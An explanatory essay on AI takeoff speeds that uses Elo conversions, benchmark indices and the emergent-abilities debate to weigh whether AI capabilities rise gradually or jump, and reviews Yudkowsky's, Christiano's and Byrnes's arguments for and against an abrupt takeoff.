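Whether a straight line on the Elo scale means steady progress depends on which measure of quality one prefers. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) responds to readers who objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. An earlier post in the series had used the chess ratings to argue that exponential growth in computing power can yield much slower growth in performance. The objection has some merit, since every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten. At 50 points a year, the odds against a fixed opponent double about every two and a half years. A jump measured in years is the same size on either measure, provided that the forecaster expected the odds to keep doubling.

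### How far AlphaGo was above trend

AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, is the hardest example to reconcile with the view that machines cross the human range gradually. In 1997, as Alexander recounts, the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. By September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. AlphaGo then beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

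Some experts had expected this to take another ten years. Just before the match with Lee, the researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year too early. Progress then slowed, so the same method would probably have given a later date in 2015, though Brundage doubted that it would have been ten years away.

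Brundage also thought much of the lead came from resources. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program was known to have used. A version with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor was only slightly better than the strongest rivals. AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2200 in the weakest configuration DeepMind tested to well over 3000 in the strongest. By adding hardware, DeepMind gained the same 800 points that would take 16 years at 50 points a year. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program, which had still improved by two or three grades within a few months. Another rival, Zen, had also just climbed the rankings, reportedly because its new version used neural networks, as AlphaGo did.

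*CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the best ratings on a server where Go programs play one another. On the full-sized board, it shows slow progress up to 2012 and a big jump in 2016. The server was closed from 2012 to 2015, so some of the jump may be ordinary progress from those years that nobody recorded. Yamashita found improvement much harder on the small nine-by-nine board.

AlphaGo kept improving quickly. In October 2017, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, that May. By the Elo formula, this is a gain of about 360 points in five months. Chess programs, at their usual rate of improvement, would have taken more than eight years to gain as much.

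If Brundage is right, AlphaGo was ahead of the trend, but by less than the jump in a hard takeoff. It got ahead because a rich company took up a problem that small teams had been working on with modest computers. He thought the step could have been much larger if everybody had waited ten or twenty years, because the same methods on later hardware might have gone from amateur level to superhuman in one step.

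### Olympiads, forecasting and freelance work

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, as the subject of a bet. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. He gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. AI reached silver-medal standard in 2024. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal performance by an experimental model. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reported that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet. Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true. A year later, according to AFP, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the 2026 problems, which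 only seven of that year's 666 human contestants matched.

AI caught up in forecasting at about the same time. In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. Ben Wilson reported in December that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. The tie is consistent with the Cup win because a team of selected professionals is harder to beat than most entrants in an open contest.

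The Remote Labor Index is the closest of these tests to ordinary work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients have paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for two other leading models of that autumn.

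Treating each project as a game against the professional who did it converts these percentages into Elo points. A score of 2.5% puts the agent about 636 points behind the professional, and 41.3% puts it about 61 points behind. That is a gain of roughly 575 points in thirteen months, while chess programs, at 43 points a year, took over thirteen years to gain as much. The conversion is rough, because projects differ in difficulty and a tie here counts as a full win, but no reasonable correction would make the gain as slow as the one in chess.

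### Whether crossings have shortened

AI has progressed about twelve times as fast at freelance work as it did at chess. The other recent results are weaker evidence of a change, because they cover only the top of the human range. Most adults would solve none of the olympiad's problems, so an AI with a silver medal is already far above the ordinary person. AI took two years to go from a silver medal to a perfect score, about as long as Watson needed for the top of the range in *Jeopardy!*. Fast crossings also happened in the 2010s. According to Brundage, AI was close to human performance at Atari video games only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, and by early 2016 its average score was about six times the human level.

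Nobody has a good measurement for general ability. Yudkowsky has conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He adds that it has taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is much longer than the single day in Alexander's illustration and much shorter than the crossing in chess.

Grace had foreseen one way general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Each doubling of computing power added only 30 to 60 points to a chess program's rating. From the correlation between brain size and intelligence, she calculated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. Crossing the human range in chess takes between 35 and 70 doublings at 30 to 60 points each, but would take only seven at 300 points each.

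She also argued that if many narrow skills each moved through the human range gradually and at different times, general performance would probably not change much faster than the individual skills did. This argument was more persuasive when every skill needed its own program. Now one model can do mathematics, forecasting and freelance projects, and improving the model can make it better at all of them at once.

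Shorter crossings are compatible with the smooth view, which is about the size of steps and not their speed, but they give observers fewer steps to see. A crossing of 49 years is long enough for dozens of generations of chess programs. If a new leading model comes out every two months, six come out during a crossing of thirteen months and one during a crossing of two months. People outside the laboratory would find it hard to tell a two-month crossing from a jump, even if it was gradual. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, went from beginner to superhuman within hours of playing against itself, with all the intermediate stages inside one training run.

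The Remote Labor Index still shows intermediate steps. The difference between 21% and 41.3% is about 170 Elo points. In chess, this would have been a jump of four years' progress, as large as the one in 2008. At the index's recent rate, it is a little under four months of progress.

Christiano wrote in 2022 that an olympiad gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on the steady growth of machine learning systems. But he said the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Go was in a similar position before AlphaGo. Freelance work is a fairer test of his view, because companies have had strong incentives to build AI that can do paid work. Progress there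 has been very fast, but no single jump has equaled years of progress at the recent rate.

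## Why single tests jump while overall measures rise steadily

Suppose an AI has to do a 20-step calculation, and its answer counts only if every step is right. If all the steps are equally hard, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
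| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Suppose an AI must get all 20 steps of a calculation right. Raising its accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% halves its mistakes, but it still fails almost nine times out of ten. Raising that accuracy from 90% to 99% adds about as many points per step, yet the final score rises from 12% to 82%. Anyone who saw only the final scores would think the AI had suddenly learned to calculate.

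Many tests of AI give no credit for a partly correct answer, so their scores can jump suddenly. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how much of the suddenness comes from the scoring and how much from the AI. This matters because a hard takeoff would be more plausible if important skills really did appear without warning.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of skills that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. One example is simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost none of it right until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached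 68 billion. At those sizes, the scores rose sharply.

Another example is a test of word meanings on which even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and was about three times the size, later scored well above chance, showing that this kind of model could learn the skill even though it hadn't appeared in GPT-3.

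Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Language models write in tokens, short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. As a model grows, its chance of getting any one token right rises smoothly. If all L tokens in an answer must be right, the score is roughly that chance raised to the power L, as in the 20-step calculation.

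"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic scores came from the way answers were marked. The same answers showed gradual improvement with model size when they were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of as entirely right or wrong. The paper also used many more problems and found that even the small models performed above chance. Smaller tests can miss this because an AI that answers one question in a thousand correctly will probably score zero on a test with a hundred questions.

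More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. For the language model LaMDA, the jumps vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues used a rule that also counts how much probability the model gave the correct option. They also produced new "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks by scoring them harshly.

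Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could make a series of small gains look like a jump. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Later work suggests the mirage argument is too sweeping. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to grade arithmetic. A model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also describe experiments by Du and colleagues in which jumps remained under smoother metrics.

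Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained models of the same size many times, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous metric. The share of models that learned the skill rose smoothly with size. A laboratory usually trains just one large model of each size, so it may see a sudden jump or a steady trend depending on luck.

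In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when skills appear during training, using saved copies of Pythia, a family of small open models, from many points in training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence by copying from an earlier part of it. The probability it gave to the right token stayed close to zero for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Pass-or-fail scoring can't explain this jump, because a probability can take any value between zero and one.

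The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on when predicting the next one, known as an attention pattern. When the researchers transplanted the new patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy gained most of the skill. Larger models learned the skill earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it. The largest model had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the skills were very narrow.

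Berti and colleagues also summarise a study by Sun and Wang, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests across 5,755 models from a public leaderboard. This is compatible with the Pythia result, because averaging across models hides jumps that happen at different points in each. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Most likely, scoring produced many of the famous jumps, while some narrow skills do appear abruptly, at a moment that depends partly on chance.

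### When only the finished result counts

Partial credit is useful for studying how models learn, but most customers need the whole task done correctly. A payroll calculation with 19 correct steps out of 20 still pays people the wrong amount. For an employer, an AI with 80% accuracy per step is useless and one with 99% is close to usable, because the chance of getting all 20 steps right rises from 1% to 82%. The employer sees a real jump, even though nothing abrupt happened inside the AI. Demand for AI could therefore rise much more suddenly than its accuracy per step.

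The same arithmetic can give the length of task an AI can manage. If it has to succeed half the time, and its accuracy per step is p, the number of steps it can complete is

number of steps = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

This gives between six and seven steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this kind of calculation to argue that short tests can make progress seem to be running out. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. The formula assumes that the AI never corrects its mistakes, so it underestimates the length of task that systems can complete when they check their own work.

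### How many S-curves make a straight line

On most tests, an AI's score follows an S-curve, as a chess program's does against a fixed opponent. An average over many tests can still rise in a straight line if the steep parts of the curves come at different times.

Imagine ten tests of increasing difficulty. AI reaches 50% on the first in year 1, on the second in year 2, and so on up to year 10. Each score follows the same curve, in which t is the year and m is the year when the score reaches 50%:

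score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4(t − m)))

| Year | Score on the fifth test | Average of all ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 2% | 35% |
| 5 | 50% | 45% |
| 6 | 98% | 55% |
| 7 | 100% | 65% |

Someone who follows the fifth test sees AI go from hopeless to nearly perfect in two years, even though the average score rises ten points every year.

The average is steady only because the midpoints are evenly spaced. If one missing ability held AI back on all ten tests, the scores would climb together once someone supplied it, and the average would jump. A steady average is therefore evidence that no such breakthrough has happened in the skills the tests cover. It is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because test writers help keep the midpoints apart by replacing tests that AI has mastered with tests that current models fail.

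Scores on a single test can rise quickly from near the bottom to near the top, as they did on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the news outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

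The S-curve explains the shape of this rise but not its speed. On the Elo scale, raising a score from 5% to 97.6% against a fixed opponent takes a gain of about 1,150 points. Chess programs gained 43 points a year, so they would have needed 27 years to make the gain that AI made on this test in fourteen months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many such tests, or benchmarks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model gets a number C for its capability, and each benchmark gets a number D for its difficulty and a number a for how steeply scores rise on it. The predicted score is then

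score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Apart from the constants, this is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce models' actual scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

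The method can compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. If a 2022 model and a 2024 model share some benchmarks, and the 2024 model shares harder ones with a 2026 model, the method can place all three on one scale. Epoch AI borrowed the idea from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who took different exams. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

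The calculation uses no dates, so it doesn't force progress to look steady. Yet the best models' capability has risen roughly in a straight line, at about 0.55 of the paper's units a year, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This is some of the best evidence that AI's overall ability rises gradually rather than in jumps, although a straight line on this scale is steady only in the sense that a straight line of Elo ratings is.

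A single overall score can also hide a jump in one skill. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If a model became far better at something the benchmarks barely cover, its score on the index would hardly change. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and few of them resemble ordinary jobs.

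The difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate until some models do well on it, because all its scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve. Ho and colleagues warned in December 2025 that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests. They had ranked FrontierMath Tier 4 among the hardest, and it stayed difficult for models for nine more months.

### The faster trend since 2024

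Growth in the best ECI score has sped up once. Epoch AI found that it was about 90% faster from April 2024 than before, rising from 0.352 to 0.689 a year in the units of Ho and colleagues. On simulated data with no acceleration, the detection method wrongly found one 38% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence on its own. But data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, also show a speed-up of about 40% later in 2024.

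In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, fitted these three measures best overall. Reasoning models, which companies began to release in late 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. They started at a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast. Some continuously accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well, so it is unclear from the data whether the rate of progress changed once or is still increasing.

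The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and training by trial and error is easy. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without this advantage.

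The index came closest to a jump when reasoning models arrived. According to Epoch AI, the best model in May 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.3. OpenAI's first reasoning models raised the record to 136.4 in September, and its o1 model raised it to 142.3 in December. Before 2024, the record had risen by six to eight points a year, so the December step alone equaled about nine to twelve months of progress at the old rate. People noticed it, and it changed how companies train AI, but a hard takeoff would need a step many times as large.

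### Crashing waves and rising tides

An index of benchmarks can't show whether AI improves smoothly at people's jobs. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* announced a study of this question in April 2026, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gave updated figures in July. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it improves at short and long tasks together, so workers can see the change coming.

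The researchers took 6,648 tasks from a US government database of occupations, keeping only those where they expected a language model to cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person.

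Across 60,845 ratings, 60% of answers met this minimum standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. Each tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) by 0.27. At that rate, an AI that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed at about 53% of ten-hour tasks. In METR's data, the same increase in length lowers the log-odds by 1.08, which would reduce 60% to about 34%. METR's steeper curve fits crashing waves, because a modest improvement in the AI turns probable failure into probable success on tasks of a certain length.

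Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years, yet the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. Both figures follow from a small upward shift in a nearly flat curve of success rate against task length. When length hardly affects success, a slightly better AI can do much longer tasks equally well. With METR's steeper slope, the same improvement would double the length only about every eleven months. Because the doubling time depends so heavily on the slope, Mertens and colleagues prefer the failure rate.

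The researchers tested several explanations for their disagreement with METR. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope. Errors in the raters' estimates of task length could flatten the curve, but they would have to be implausibly large. The researchers think it matters more that METR's tasks are mostly programming and research problems with definite solutions, while theirs cover a broad range of occupations.

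The format of the tasks may matter just as much. Each task came as a short description containing all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, even if the task would take a person several days. They didn't have to open files, use software or build on their own earlier work, so a long task gave them few extra chances to make a mistake that ruined the rest. The study shows steady improvement in written answers, but it doesn't rule out sudden jumps in long projects.

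AI has improved far faster on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whole projects, and its progress there looks much more like a sudden wave than a steady rise. On the Elo scale, AI gained roughly 575 points on that index in thirteen months, while going from 60% to 70% in fifteen months is a gain of about 77 points.

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will do most of the tasks they studied to the minimum standard 88% to 97% of the time. They call this an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow. The freelance results make it look more like a cautious estimate.

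### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best recent candidate for a jump. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. That put it about four months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend.

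Outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index put it roughly on trend. These estimates aren't independent evidence, because both charts use the same Anthropic data, as a reader of Todd's article pointed out. The outsiders converted that data to Epoch AI's scale, and the conversion is uncertain. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and overlaps too little with the public data for a direct comparison. Todd's best guess is that it gives more weight to programming and to tasks that AI carries out on its own.

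The two charts also compare Mythos with different models. Anthropic's chart contains only its own models, while the converted chart includes OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic had been somewhat behind on the public index, where its Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. A company that catches up will be above its own trend even if the record for the whole industry rises at the usual rate.

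The jump was probably larger in hacking. Epoch AI concluded in June that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

A single model can't show whether a trend has become steeper. Anthropic's estimate of the speedup depends heavily on when the trend is assumed to have changed. If it changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth since then was 1.86 times as fast as before, but if it changed with Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos, growth was 4.28 times as fast. Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days after the Mythos announcement, was back on the old trend. It came too soon to have gained much from Mythos, so it is only weak evidence against a lasting change.

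In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. The trend would be steeper only if further models kept rising above the old line. The step to this level was small by the standard of a hard takeoff. It equaled about six months of progress, while the largest step in the history of chess programs equaled four years.

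## The arguments for an abrupt jump, and the replies

People who expect a hard takeoff think AI's fairly steady progress so far is a poor guide to the future. They think AI still lacks something important, and that its abilities will jump when somebody supplies it. They argue from the difference between humans and chimpanzees, from the chance of finding a better method, from resources that AI cannot yet use well, and from the effect of automating the last human step in a job.

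### Humans and chimpanzees

Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design, although the human brain is about three times as large. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, and chimpanzees use only simple tools, such as sticks to fish for termites. Yudkowsky discusses this comparison at length in the 2021 debate, part of which appears in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) with his comments on Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but less than 10% of humans' impact on the world.

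Yudkowsky argues that a fairly small change to a brain can make it capable in many fields at once. Natural selection made early humans better at chipping hand axes and outwitting one another. Much later, people with essentially the same brains built nuclear power stations, a task unlike anything their ancestors had faced. Evolution adds a few genes at a time, so he reasons that the change that made this possible was fairly small. If AI researchers found a similar change, the first system to have it could be far more capable than the one before.

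Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for being useful, which is why they are nearly useless at everything else. He argues that selection usually improves its target gradually, while side effects can change abruptly, and that technological power was a side effect of evolution. AI companies do select for usefulness, so usefulness should rise gradually. If the ability to learn anything at all is so valuable, developers will accept slow or expensive systems to get it early, so the first AI with that ability will be weak in other ways.

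Yudkowsky accepts that the curve may look different when people aim for general ability, but he objects that Christiano explains away the one known case without working out what curve to expect instead. A weak first version might also give little warning, because its developers could quickly retrain it with a hundred times the computing power.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, focuses on culture, the knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. A commenter on it says the matter depends on two questions. The first is whether any simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If there was no such change, evolution hadn't missed anything, the sharp transition is part of building this kind of mind, and we should expect AI to go through it too. If there was one, evolution missed it for a long time, and the second question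 is whether AI developers will always try simple, powerful changes promptly. They search more deliberately than evolution does, but they can't try an idea that nobody has had.

The human leap may also have come from culture rather than from a missing piece of intelligence. AI Impacts points out that humans may owe their success less to individual brainpower than to language and other ways of sharing discoveries. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that what animals learn during their lives dies with them, and only a slight change in the mix of genes passes to the next generation. Humans largely escaped this limit by teaching their children. AI developers never faced it, since they can keep a trained model, copy it and build on it. Language models also start by learning from a large share of what people have written.

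The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that a small change in design can bring a huge gain in power, but weaker evidence that AI still has such a change ahead of it. In 2021 Yudkowsky challenged his opponents to describe an AI general enough to transform the economy but too limited to go straight on to superintelligence. Language models haven't doubled world output, but they now do a wide range of paid work while remaining well short of superintelligence. They are roughly the kind of intermediate system that Christiano expected.

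### A better method found late

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that language models are the wrong kind of system and will never reach superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that somebody will eventually discover a very different method, closer to how the brain learns. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden rise to superintelligence.) He tends to say this will take 5 to 25 years.

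His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which consists of about 100 million units with broadly similar wiring. He considers it a single learning method that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, which is rather small, so the method can't be enormously complicated. Nobody knows how it works, although researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to find out. At least one very powerful learning method therefore remains undiscovered.

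Byrnes expects that a new method would not need the decades of improvement that chess programs needed, because it would learn differently from language models. Language models become useful early by imitating human writing, but a brain-like system would have to work out almost everything for itself, as AlphaZero did in Go. It would get little attention until it could do intellectual work that language models can't. By then, he argues, its developers would already have solved every problem that could keep it from superintelligence.

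He guesses that going from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence would take up to 30 person-years of research, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario implies millions. This would take at most two calendar years, and perhaps only a single training run. He also thinks one gaming graphics card might provide enough computing power for the training. None of these estimates depends on AI improving itself.

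The usual reply is Christiano's point that slightly worse versions come first. A commenter on Byrnes's post applies this to the scenario, arguing that early versions of the new method would be inefficient, so they would first become useful on huge clusters of computers, and developers would combine them with language models. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with far more hardware would have trained a system that automates much of AI research. The commenter also denies that a simple idea leads to quick results. Thirty pages would be enough to explain the core of a modern language model, but developing it into today's models took years.

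Yudkowsky and Byrnes both give counterexamples. Yudkowsky notes that the slightly worse predecessor of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction was the same reactor an hour earlier. A year before Bitcoin, no currency with 95% of its ideas was handling a tenth of its transactions. Byrnes mentions wheels on suitcases, which people could have added much sooner, but he concedes that such cases are rare where the possible profits are extreme, as they are in AI.

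Byrnes also cites the study of cause and effect, which was confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. A simple method of learning could take people just as long to find, though AI might help. Byrnes expects language models to play only a minor part in that search, as programming tools do. If they play a major part, AI will already be very capable when the new method arrives, so the step up from existing systems will be smaller.

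A better method doesn't by itself cause a jump. Suppose the best existing AI scores 100 and gains two points a year, while a new method scores 20 and gains 40 points a year.

| Year | Old method | New method | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 60 | 102 |
| 2 | 104 | 100 | 104 |
| 3 | 106 | 140 | 140 |
| 4 | 108 | 180 | 180 |

The new method overtakes the old one early in the third year. The two are equal at that point, so the best score starts to rise twenty times as fast but doesn't jump. If a new system comes out every month, each one after that adds about 20 months of progress at the old rate. If only one comes out each year, the best score goes from 104 to 140 in one step, which is 18 years of progress at the old rate. Anyone who had been testing the new method would have seen this coming two years ahead.

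A true jump requires the new method to stay hidden or useless until it is already far better than the old one. Byrnes claims that his system would be useless until it was nearly finished, which would meet this requirement. This is the weakest part of his case, because developers usually find some use for a half-working system, especially when they can combine it with one that works. A sudden change in the rate of progress is more plausible and could be nearly as disruptive.

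### Resources waiting for a missing part

An overhang is a stock of a resource that people can't fully use until they have something else. If computing power, data or knowledge has built up while AI lacks one component, supplying that component could make all of it usable at once.

Byrnes's estimates imply a huge overhang of computing power. He thinks his brain-like system would need less than a thousandth of the computing power that went into training language models in 2022, when OpenAI probably did most of the training of GPT-4. On that estimate, the computers that trained GPT-4 could have trained a thousand such systems instead. He also describes a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. He argues that once researchers understood roughly how the brain works, they could quickly work through these papers to find further improvements.

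Another version of the argument is that whoever finds a good AI design will have enough computers to run a vast number of copies. Searching for the design takes more computing power than training one system, and training takes more than running it. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of nearly all software. A company that writes a better music player can put it on millions of machines straight away, but those machines already have a player that is only slightly worse, so copying can make an existing jump bigger but can't cause one.

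Another version of the argument is that if the human brain's extra size accounts for most of the gap between people and chimpanzees, adding hardware to an AI might bring outsized gains. Yudkowsky imagines developers who build a working artificial brain, make it a hundred times larger and run some of its thoughts ten thousand times faster. AI Impacts asks why developers would leave hardware until the end if it is such an easy way to improve AI. Christiano's side would expect companies to use size, speed and copying well before their systems reach human level, to make up for whatever else those systems lack.

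Byrnes answers that this can't be true of every ingredient. He argues that gradual progress would require an obstacle that lets AI become impressive but keeps it from superintelligence for years, and he can't think of one. The commenter beneath his post suggests that the obstacle could be inefficiency. The first systems of the new kind might need a thousand times as much computing power as the brain to match a top human expert, and closing that gap would take a long time. Language models have become more efficient in many steps, which seems to support this, but Byrnes thinks those gains came largely from their dependence on data and computing power and wouldn't carry over to the new systems.

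The overhang argument therefore gives little support for a jump on its own, since it needs a missing part that arrives suddenly. It also depends on how much the new method resembles the old. AI companies already use nearly all the computing power they can get, so there would be a large surplus only if the new method needed far less, for example a thousandth as much.

### When the last human step goes

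Many jobs are chains of steps that must all be done before the work is finished. As long as one step needs a person, that person limits how fast the work goes. Suppose a job has 20 steps and each takes a person an hour. The next table gives the output per day as AI takes over more of the steps, compared with a person working alone.

| Steps AI does | Output if AI takes a minute per step | Output if AI takes a second per step |
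|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 9 | 10 |
| 19 | 15 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 3,600 |

AI takes over the first 19 of the 20 steps with little drama, because people still do the rest. When AI takes over the last step, output becomes four times as large if it takes a minute per step, and about 180 times as large if it takes a second. The last ability AI gained may have been no more impressive than the 19 before it.

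The reply is that people fill the gaps, so output rises in stages. For example, AI Impacts argues that self-driving cars won't suddenly make cars better at navigation, because human drivers already use computers for that. AI Impacts acknowledges on the same page that this doesn't work for every ability. A computer may react much faster than a person, but a human driver can't use its reactions. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough for every road, they may be far better than people at noticing cyclists, so cyclists' safety could improve abruptly.

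The table supports the reply for the first nineteen steps, but not for the twentieth. In practice, the final leap should be smaller for two reasons. Removing the last person usually exposes another delay, such as a delivery, a laboratory experiment or a customer who takes a week to decide. Jobs also lose their last human step at different times, so total output rises more smoothly than output in any one job. The second reason would not hold if most jobs still needed a person because AI lacked the same ability, such as noticing its own mistakes. AI research is itself a chain of tasks, and a leap in its output would affect all later progress.

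AI Impacts offers a more general reply, based on economics. It imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who know this will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed may then jump, but the new gun costs so much that buyers get little more for their money. This argument holds only if people can see the threshold in advance and reach it sooner by spending more, so it doesn't apply if the crucial step turns out to be cheap and unexpected.

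### Jumps in the history of technology

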